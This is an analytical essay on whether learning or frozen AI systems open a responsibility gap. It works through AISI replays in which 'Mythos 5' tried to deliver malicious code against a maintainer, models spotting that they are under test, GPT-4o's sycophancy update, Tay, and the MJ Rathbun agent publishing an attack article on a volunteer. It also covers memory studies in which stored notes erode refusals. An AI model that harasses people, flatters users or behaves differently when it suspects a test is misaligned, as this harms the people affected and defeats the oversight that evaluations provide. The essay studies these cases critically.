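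Tests can miss rare behaviour even in a situation that someone has anticipated. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 3% chance of catching it. If operators then run the model a million times, they can expect the harmful behaviour about 100 times.

Sampling adds more variation. A model builds its answer one token at a time, and at each step it gives every candidate a score. The software usually turns the scores into probabilities and picks at random:

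p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, and T is a setting called temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always picks the candidate with the highest score.

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a bad decision at each step of a long task, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad decision in 200 steps is about 87%. Outcomes varied in the replays too. Starting from the same summary with the same order not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped attacking in 22 trials and continued in three, though the simulator's replies also varied.

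A frozen model often gives different answers to the same request at temperature zero, although that setting should make it repeat itself exactly. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight as New York City.

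The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. When two candidates for the next word have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the answer can change too.

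He and colleagues then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same, though the model ran more slowly. So a developer can remove this kind of unpredictability. Doing so would make an accident easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't show what the model will do with a request it has never received.

A frozen model can also pick up new behaviour from examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a few invented words and their meanings, it can use them correctly in the next sentence. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriyanov and colleagues (2025) left the models' weights unchanged, filled the context with examples of bad answers on one narrow subject, and then asked about other subjects. In the October 2025 version of the study, three leading models gave harmful or otherwise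 misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time after 64 such examples, and the rate reached up to 58% with 256 examples.

Few ordinary users will paste in 256 bad answers, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. An agent on a long task, however, fills much of its context with its own work. Järviniemi and colleagues saw Mythos 5's answers shift in this way during the replayed attack. In 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, they asked it after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that he was simulated. In 18 of the 25 runs, a separate AI review judged that what the model had seen since the start suggested he was real.

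That is a change in behaviour during operation, caused partly by the machine's own actions. It ends with the run and leaves the rules in the weights unchanged, so it is not what Matthias meant by learning. The difference would not have mattered much to the affected maintainer.

### Did the next version correct the fault?

Later Claude models did much better in AISI's simulations. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300 (0.3%), and Opus 5.5 never did. If training caused the improvement, Anthropic found a fault and removed it within months, which is the sort of control Matthias thought a manufacturer lost.

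Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI is less sure, because the newer models were also much better at noticing when their conduct was being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary work. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

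This makes a frozen model harder to predict as well as to correct. Its test results carry over to real use only if it behaves the same way in both. Even with identical weights, it may behave differently if some detail of the context reveals that it is being tested. This problem should shrink as developers make their tests more realistic.

OpenAI's models moved the other way, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's 0% is only limited reassurance, because the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack was practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the rise. A developer can try to correct a fault in a new version, but that version may also be able to carry out a bad idea that its predecessor could not.

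Someone also has to check the correction, preferably someone outside the company that made it. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's own figures for that model came out in October. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model altogether without finding the fault.

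### Two readings of the case

On one reading, Mythos 5 fits Matthias's argument badly. His elevator company could blame the building's traffic, which had changed the controller after installation. Anthropic has no comparable outside cause to blame. The model's tendencies came from training that Anthropic designed, and they could already have been detected on the day of release. If the researchers are right that training favoured convenient conclusions, the fault was a side effect of Anthropic's own choices.

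*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, which applies Matthias's argument to chatbots, supports the same conclusion if we take its description of self-adjusting networks literally. A conversation changes the signals passing through a frozen chatbot's network but not the network itself.

On the opposite reading, having fixed weights did little to make Mythos 5 predictable. Nobody could have found the tendency by inspecting the weights, and after months of work AISI still had only a hypothesis about its cause. This fits well with the lack of control and foresight that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes in AI agents. The elevator could do little worse than send a car to the wrong floor, whereas Mythos 5 could do almost anything a person with a computer and an internet connection can do. A test might reveal any one of those things, but no developer can test for all of them. In this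 respect a frozen agent may fit the argument better than Matthias's own machines, even those that kept learning.

Statelessness, the fact that a model keeps nothing from one run to the next, might add to the responsibility gap, but it is a weak reason for finding one among the people involved. A person caught trying to trick a maintainer could explain herself afterwards and might behave differently next time, whereas Mythos 5 could take nothing from the warning into its next run. Anyone who questions it later gets a new answer based on whatever record she supplies, and the replays showed that such answers can be a poor guide to what it does. But the people involved keep the records even if the model doesn't, and its lack of lasting memory made the replays easier to interpret.

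Much of the disagreement is about how specific a developer's knowledge must be for the developer to be responsible. Anthropic knew about the general risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges in its list of limitations that misalignment which appears only in some contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. If responsibility requires knowing that Mythos 5 in particular would act against outsiders when it got stuck, Anthropic probably did not know this in June, though it could have learned it from a handful of simulated runs.

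## Two chatbots withdrawn by their makers: Tay in 2016 and GPT-4o in 2025

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed between updates. If a maker loses control of a chatbot because it learns in use, Microsoft should have had a better excuse than OpenAI for how its chatbot behaved.

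### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's description, reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes (2016), the company built Tay from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

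Within hours Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, including Holocaust denial. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had posted nearly 100,000 tweets, according to Scherer's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016).

Microsoft's first reaction sounded rather like the defence Matthias gave his elevator manufacturer. In an emailed statement that Snopes quotes, the company said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how people were treating it. A couple of days after the launch, however, Microsoft said that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time," it wrote in the later statement, which Neville Hobson quotes on his website.

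Microsoft accepted blame only for failing to foresee what happened, and did not treat Tay's tweets as if its staff had written them. A company also has commercial reasons to apologise, so Microsoft's acceptance of responsibility doesn't prove that blaming it is fair. But it does weaken the idea that a maker has nothing to answer for when its machine learns in use.

### Did Tay learn from its users?

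Most people describe Tay as a chatbot that learned to be offensive from abusive users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes Tay as absorbing hate speech as part of its learning process. Scherer writes that Tay began by repeating what trolls told it and later made offensive remarks without prompting.

The evidence for this is weaker than the story suggests. If a user typed "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever text came next, and this produced many of its worst tweets. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from public posts. Users of the message board 4chan started provoking Tay at about 11:00 but had little success for hours. At about 16:50 somebody found the repeating function by chance, and five minutes later somebody else posted instructions.

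The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated text and reused it, then withdrew this after finding no evidence that the phrases came back in later tweets. At least one offensive tweet did appear without the command. It linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, but to the blogger it looked like the sort of clumsy sentence that a program produces from a large body of text. None of this is conclusive. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, and many of the offensive tweets had already disappeared. Even whether the repeating function was built in or learned is still unclear, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*

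If Microsoft's programmers wrote the function, a frozen Tay would have repeated the same slurs, and the case would be more like Matthias's exploding candle than his learning elevator. The blogger guessed that developers had used the command for testing and that someone should have removed it before launch. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky take Tay to illustrate a problem with the nature of learning software, but it may instead illustrate a problem with checking software before release.

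Learning in use can corrupt a chatbot. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose bot began making racist remarks a day or two after it went live. The developer checked the logs and traced the problem to one particularly vitriolic user, then left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Months later it still made the occasional racist remark. This bot fits Matthias's description of a learning machine much better than Tay does, yet its developer found the cause and could have switched the bot off, but decided not to.

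Scherer doubted that the cause would always be so easy to trace. A large system might pick up bad behavior from thousands of people who each contributed a little, some without knowing that it was learning from them. Blaming any one of them would seem unfair. Warning labels wouldn't help, since asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would have done little to deter the trolls. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

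Scherer thinks nobody familiar with social media should have been surprised by what happened to Tay. In Microsoft's favour, BuzzFeed News reports that the company had released similar bots in China and Japan without anything like this happening. But a good record with one group of users is limited evidence about another, just as the cancer classifier's error rate might not hold in a clinic with different slides. Microsoft had also given Tay filters, so it knew that some people would try to misuse it.

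### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

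Each update involves more training. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

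An invented example shows how that can happen without anybody wanting a flattering model. Suppose there are just two signals, and the total reward is

R = (1 − w)P + wU

where P is the score from the main signal, U is the score from user ratings, and w is the weight the developer gives to the ratings. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, because it is good advice that people don't enjoy. A flattering answer gets P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips when w passes 0.375, and from then on every round of training pushes the model towards flattery.

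OpenAI's staff had a harder problem than this, because the company had more than two signals and changed several things at once. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A few days later, in what it called an early assessment, it said that changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

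Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the new version, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

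The user trial was a poor check for flattery. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training on their ratings and when the developer asks new users whether they like it. The testers were the only part of the review with much chance of noticing the problem.

GPT-4o had fixed weights and still surprised its developer, as Mythos 5 did a year later. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. Nearly everything known about the training and the tests comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking candid. But the detail about the testers is probably true, because it makes the company look worse.

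### Who let the users' influence in?

Users helped to shape the behaviour of both chatbots. Whatever Tay picked up from its users took effect without anyone at Microsoft approving it. But the thumbs-up ratings affected GPT-4o only after people at OpenAI decided to train on them, combined the result with other changes, tested it and released it. Someone could have objected at any of those stages, and the testers did, in effect, object.

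OpenAI's accounts don't name the people who approved the launch, but the company must know who they were. They had a date, test results, a warning and an existing version they could have kept. They knew that experienced colleagues thought something was wrong, though not that the model would encourage a particular person to do something rash. The company in Matthias's elevator example knows less than this. A company that continually retrains a model from live use, as Cursor does with its coding assistant, leaves less time for anyone to object.

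### How the makers stopped them

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places in the context before the user's conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

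OpenAI therefore took about four days to remove the fixed model completely, while Microsoft took 16 hours to remove the learner. The main reason is probably that anyone on Twitter could read Tay's slurs, whereas GPT-4o flattered people in private and many of them enjoyed it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update led even one in 100,000 of them to make a rash decision, that would be 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not undo their decisions.

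Both companies could stop their chatbots because they ran them on their own computers. Freezing the weights would not have given them this power, since a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open model even if their weights are frozen.

Fixed versions also helped OpenAI because it could restore an earlier one. Microsoft took Tay down altogether. Almost a week later, according to Snopes, the company accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it, a mistake that can't be blamed on machine learning, and the bot spammed hundreds of followers.

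### The operator's product can change overnight

Hosting gives the developer some control that the operator would otherwise have. A hosted update can change what the machine does while the operator carries on as before, so what she learned from the manual may no longer be true. OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

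Suppose a debt-advice charity lets its staff draft letters with ChatGPT. In March the manager tests it on 40 bad financial plans, and it endorses two. She decides that her staff can catch errors that occur at that rate. After the April update, her staff are relying on a version she never tested. It might endorse ten of the same plans, but she has no reason to repeat the test unless she knows that something has changed.

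Under Matthias's own rule, responsibility should move back to the manufacturer here, because the machine no longer behaves as the operator had good reason to expect. A better release note would only partly have changed that. OpenAI could have told the charity about the new version, but it couldn't have warned about flattery it had failed to notice. The manager would have known to test again, which is useful, though many small organisations would not have had the time. Regulators of medical software try to address this problem by approving some kinds of change in advance.

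A developer can also offer a pinned version, a dated copy that it promises not to change. The operator's test results then stay valid, but the pinned version also keeps any faults that the developer has fixed in later ones. Pinning gives the operator back some control, but only for as long as the developer keeps offering that version. When it stops, she has to move to another model and test that, or give up the product. Unless she has a copy of the weights and the computers to run it, she can only decide whether to use what the developer offers.

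By running the 40 questions every morning, she would at least find out about a change on the day it happened. If she then carried on despite ten bad answers, she would share the responsibility for what followed.

### Johnson's reply to Matthias

Microsoft chose to release Tay, and OpenAI chose to release GPT-4o. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson (2014) argues that choices like these are the main thing Matthias leaves out. She accepts that people might one day build machines nobody can understand or control, but she objects to the idea that a responsibility gap would follow from the nature of the machines.

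Johnson first disputes Matthias's assumption that the spread of learning machines is more or less unavoidable. She argues that researchers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all push development in different directions, and that no outcome is inevitable. One of her examples is a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested that the development of future military robots would focus less on autonomy and more on supporting human decisions.

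Her central argument is that a responsibility gap requires people to make two separate decisions. They have to create, release and accept machines that are out of control, and they also have to accept that no human answers for what the machines do. They can make the first decision without the second, since a society could allow an unpredictable machine on the condition that its maker answers for whatever it does.

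Johnson uses "responsibility" mainly to mean accountability, which she defines following the political scientist Mark Bovens. An accountable person must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a court, a client or the public. The forum can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. This relationship depends on shared expectations, which people can write into laws, contracts and professional codes. Many people usually contribute to a technology, so several may have to account for different parts of it. Johnson also makes the practical argument that keeping humans accountable pressures developers to make their products safe.

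The first half of her argument holds up well in these cases. Nothing forced Microsoft to test Tay on all of Twitter. It could have started with a few hundred invited users, or reviewed what Tay took in before letting Tay use it. OpenAI had even less of a claim to necessity. Matthias suggests in a footnote that an elevator maker might have no safe alternative to sell, but OpenAI had one in the previous version of GPT-4o, which was already running and which the company restored within days.

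Accountability in Bovens's sense was patchier. Both companies explained themselves publicly, OpenAI in some detail, but Microsoft's explanation left outsiders guessing how Tay learned, or whether it had learned much at all. Despite public criticism, each company decided what to disclose, and no forum in these episodes could make either one answer a question it preferred to avoid. Johnson can say that this is her point, since people could set up such a forum if they wanted one. But her argument is then less comforting than it first appears, because a gap that depends on human choices will stay open if people choose badly.

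Matthias has moved some way in this direction. In an interview for *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (The Irish Times, 2023), he warned that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss". He still thought unpredictable AI was part of the reason, but no longer regarded it as the main problem. He wanted a sense of accountability that also covers multinational companies, politicians and the rich, and he complained that people had got used to nobody being held responsible for things that happen every day.

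### A decision to release is not control over an act

Matthias still has a good answer to Johnson. He claimed that it would be unjust to hold somebody responsible for a learning machine if that person lacked control over what it did. He never denied that a society could arrange to do so. A company could agree that whichever engineer is on duty will take the blame for anything its chatbot writes. Even if everyone knew and accepted the rule, the engineer would not deserve the blame.

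This is why Matthias distinguished responsibility for selling a machine from responsibility for what it later did. Microsoft's staff decided to put a chatbot on Twitter, but none of them chose to have it deny the Holocaust. They can owe the public an explanation for the launch without being to blame for the tweet in the way a person who wrote it would be. Microsoft's apology for "not seeing this possibility" fits this distinction quite well.

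The distinction is less useful for GPT-4o. The fault was a general tendency to flatter, which came from an update OpenAI's staff had chosen to train and release, though they didn't choose any particular flattering reply. The tendency showed up across a huge number of conversations, and some of their testers had sensed it before the release. When the harm lies in a general tendency, the decision to release is much more closely connected to the harmful behaviour than it was for Matthias's elevator.

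Matthias's answer still largely holds for a single conversation. If the updated model encouraged one user to leave his job, nobody at OpenAI knew about him or chose those words. But the people there are responsible for making such replies more likely for everyone who asked. They may be to blame for what happened to this man, or only for putting him at risk. Philosophers ask the same question about drunk drivers who happen to hit someone and drunk drivers who get home safely.

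## A frozen model with a memory it can rewrite: the MJ Rathbun agent

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected the change, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. Shambaugh described the episode in four blog posts, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

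Microsoft and OpenAI could withdraw their chatbots because each company ran the whole system. Here, no single party did. An anonymous person operated the agent using models from several companies and free software written by someone else. The models' weights presumably stayed fixed, since one customer's use of a hosted model doesn't ordinarily change them. But the agent read a set of text files every time it started, and it could rewrite them.

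### The refusal and the article

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Like other free software projects, it had been receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so its maintainers required that a human be able to show they understood each new contribution.

The agent had picked a small speed improvement that the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers. In a second post under the same title, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself. He spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. He closed the agent's request, commenting that the task was for human contributors. According to the blog DeepakNess, the agent replied on the same page about 30 minutes later, linking to its article and telling him to judge the code, not the coder.

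The article was about 1,100 words long. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. The article accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and some of its details were false. The agent later posted an apology but left the article up. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article.

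The maintainers later decided the speed gain varied too much between computers to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a human either.

### Text files that the agent can edit

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program released about two weeks before the incident. OpenClaw connects a language model to a computer so the model can run commands and use online accounts. It stores whatever should carry over between sessions in plain text files. One of these, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. The agent reads it at the start of each session, which places it in the model's context along with the day's work.

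Both the person who sets up the agent and the agent itself can edit this file. OpenClaw's default version ends with the words "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

In the notation used earlier, this is a frozen model with memory, f(W, Mₜ, xₜ), and the soul file is part of M. Many memories hold facts, such as a customer's preference for email, but the soul file holds instructions about how to behave, which the model can change as well as follow. Suppose an agent wins an argument with a maintainer and adds a line about standing its ground. That line will be in its context when the next argument starts, and will affect both how it argues and what it writes in the file afterwards. Over many sessions, the file could change a lot without anyone having chosen the result.

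MJ Rathbun's file opened by describing the agent as a god of scientific programming. It encouraged the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not stand down when it was right. It also contained one firm rule, coarsely worded, against being nasty to people or leaking private information. It contained no instruction to attack anybody. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because people who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training.

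### What the operator said and what others can check

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh quotes their account in a fourth post, which the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces. The operator called the agent a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software by itself. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers so no single company would see everything it did. They told it to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. They also told it to keep a blog so they could read about its work instead of getting messages.

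The operator says that after that, they mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They say they didn't order the article or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally.

They also say they don't know when the lines about championing free speech and not standing down got into the soul file, or when those lines changed. They do mention that the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages to one another.

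Outsiders can check very little of this. The code, the refusal, the replies and their times are public on GitHub, and Shambaugh used them to chart the agent's activity in his third post on The Shamblog. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the article eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so software almost certainly produced most of this activity. But these records wouldn't show a private message from the operator ordering the article.

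The soul file is not independent evidence either. The operator's copy matches one that appeared on the agent's blog, apart from some lines missing at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. He takes the second possibility seriously partly because of the operator's anonymity, the half-hearted apology and the lack of private logs. Willison (2026), a software developer, thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

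These odds seem reasonable, but they limit what we can conclude from the case. If the operator ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and there is no responsibility gap. The case most closely resembles Matthias's machines if the agent wrote the combative lines itself. Shambaugh gives no separate figure for that possibility and suspects that both the operator and the agent contributed to the file. Even if we assign that possibility half of his 75%, its probability is only 37.5%, so it probably didn't happen.

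The free-speech line also misspells "amendment", which a person is much more likely to do than a language model. So the operator may well have written that line, which is one of the two whose origin they say they can't trace.

### Who had control over the agent

The operator had the most control. They gave the agent a public blog and told it to stop asking before it replied to people. If their account is true, they could not have predicted an article about Shambaugh. But even without predicting it, they could have insisted on approving anything the agent published about a named person.

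They met Matthias's condition for control even more clearly in the six days after the article appeared. They knew about the reaction and could have deleted the article or switched the agent off, but they left the agent running for those six days and haven't explained why.

In a GitHub comment, the agent, or somebody posting as it, argued that the operator bore less responsibility than people thought. It wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also shut an agent down. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive. He gives the comment little weight, partly because it also claimed that the agent had deployed itself.

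OpenClaw's developers chose the default text that invites the agent to rewrite its own character. They could have let it store facts while keeping its character fixed, or required the user to approve each edit. MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but that works only if the model follows it. OpenClaw's developers knew nothing about Shambaugh, and any operator could delete the invitation, so the developers are hardly to blame for the article. But they did decide to release an agent that could change its own rules, and Johnson thinks people should have to justify decisions of that kind.

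The companies that trained the models are harder to judge because nobody has identified which models the agent used. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *AI Coding Agent 'MJ Rathbun' Allegedly Published Personalized Accusatory Blog Post*, lists both the operator and the model as unknown. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write an article like this when asked on their websites, but some model wrote one after reading a page of plain English.

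A developer could have tested for this weakness before release by giving its model an assertive character file, rejecting the model's code and watching what it did next. The operator switched between providers, which made the overall pattern harder for any one company to see. But if a hosted model wrote the article, the model's provider processed the full text and had at least a chance to stop it.

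Shambaugh worries mainly that nobody can trace an agent like this to a person. That is a different problem from Matthias's, because the operator may well be blameworthy in the ordinary way, even if nobody knows who they are. Shambaugh wants rules that would identify agents and tie them to their operators. Such rules would help a great deal here, but they wouldn't help when the operator is known and couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do.

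### The rover's database and the agent's files

Matthias's rover also learned by adding records to a store, and its programmer could say that the fatal records came from Mars, not from him. OpenClaw's developers can similarly say that whatever MJ Rathbun added to its soul file did not come from them.

The agent was less predictable than the rover for two reasons. The rover collected facts about the ground, but its rule of treating similar-looking ground alike stayed as the programmer had written it, whereas MJ Rathbun could rewrite its own rules. MJ Rathbun also operated among people who might want to influence it, unlike the rover on Mars. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots.

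But the operator was much better placed to find out what had changed. The soul file is a few hundred words of English on a machine they controlled, and anyone could read it in two minutes. The operator could also have easily kept its history in Git, a tool for recording changes to files that MJ Rathbun routinely used to submit code. They could then have seen on what day each line appeared, looked up what the agent was doing at the time, and restored the earlier text.

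Shambaugh asked for this history before the operator came forward. OpenClaw has since made such records easier to keep. It advertises full backups in the documentation for its *v2026.10.1* release, which also has pages on versioned state and provenance.

So the operator, unlike the elevator company, could have found out in two minutes, which makes ignorance a much weaker excuse as long as there was a reason to look. The operator had a reason, because the experiment let an agent run by itself with a file that invited the agent to change it. Not checking that file looks like negligence.

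But I suspect reading the file would have helped only partly, because many careful readers would have found it harmless. They would have noticed the combative lines, but also the rule against being nasty, and they might reasonably have expected the agent to follow the rule. Failing to read the file was therefore probably a smaller fault than letting the agent publish without review. A reader would still learn that something has changed, which is a good reason to test the agent again.

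Reading every rule also becomes impractical when the store is large. Suppose a bank's agents handle 2,000 conversations a day and write one rule after each. At a minute per rule, reading them all would take about 33 hours of work a day. The bank would have to read a sample or use software to flag suspicious entries, and it would miss some. It could still search the store after an accident, which the owner of an unreadable network couldn't do. But before the accident, it might know little more about its agents than Matthias's manufacturer knew about the elevator.

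### Three experiments with and without memory

AISI could put Mythos 5 back in its July situation and edit its notes. Outsiders can't do that with MJ Rathbun because they don't know which models it used or how its files changed. Experiments are better evidence of the effect of memory itself. Tablan and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested whether memory makes a banking agent more successful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it makes agents less safe. All three studies compared models with and without a memory, keeping the weights the same.

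| Experiment | Model | Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | Banking tasks solved | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Banking tasks solved | 24.8% | 39.7% |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unsafe answers to questions | 27.3% | 67.0% |
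| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Unsafe conduct in tasks with tools | 78.3% | 77.1% |

The banking figures with memory are for agents that received the correct steps after each failure. The averages don't show how the gap grew over repeated attempts. The versions of each model with and without memory started out nearly equal, and only the store was different by the end. On the first attempt, when the store had only begun to fill, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks with memory and 6 without. By the fourth attempt, it solved 23 with memory and had not improved without it. Claude Sonnet 5 with memory went from 26 tasks to 48.

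Progress was uneven. When Mistral Large with corrections had solved a task on one attempt, it failed the same task on the next about a third of the time.

Tablan and colleagues then gave each model the other's notes and stopped it from adding more. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of its attempts with Claude's notes, a higher rate than when it was building its own. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral's notes, up from 24.8% without any. So an operator who switches models, as MJ Rathbun's did, can carry over much of what the agent has learned, but the new model's developer will have had no chance to test the model with those notes.

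These results come from one run of each version in one domain, so another run might give somewhat different numbers. However, the transfer result makes it less likely that the notes were just a list of answers that only the model that wrote them could use.

**Refusals.** Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds, writing down strategies as it went. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor fulfilled about a quarter of the requests.

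This is a very large drop for notes about fixing bugs to cause. But it comes from one model, and the comparison was between a context with strategies and one without. A better control would have included the same amount of unrelated technical text. The agent may have learned something specific that weakened its refusals, or a page of coding advice may just have made it more likely to write code. For an operator the result is much the same, because the memory adds that advice to the model's context every time.

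The researchers also tried telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

In another test, the researchers gave seven models made-up records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The records showed that some shortcut had earned good ratings. None of the models behaved unsafely without the records, but with the records they did so in about 72% of cases on average. In one example, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

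The researchers wrote those records by hand, so this test can't show whether an agent would pick up such habits by itself. To find out, they ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds but had become much less safe by round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to connect refunds with good ratings.

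A company that approved this agent after round 50 would have been wrong about it ten rounds later. Ten requests are a small test, and this was one simulation, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. Still, the researchers could identify the conversation that probably caused the change, which Matthias thought people would be unable to do with a learning neural network.

Xie and colleagues started with memory stores that already contained bad advice. They wrote 108 questions on subjects such as healthcare and finance, and 83 tasks that required tools such as email. The stores mixed accurate entries with ones that left out a warning or drew a general rule from one lucky experience. The researchers ran nine models through three rounds and added each model's answers to its store after every round.

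The table gives first-round results. On the questions, misleading memories made all three models that the researchers also tested without memory perform much worse. On the tasks with tools, they made almost no difference to the two models tested with and without memory, which behaved unsafely in more than three-quarters of cases in both conditions. Without memory, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on those tasks still rose from 78% to 89% over the three rounds, perhaps because the later tasks were harder. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that misleading memories can make a model's advice worse, but it does little to show that they worsen its use of tools.

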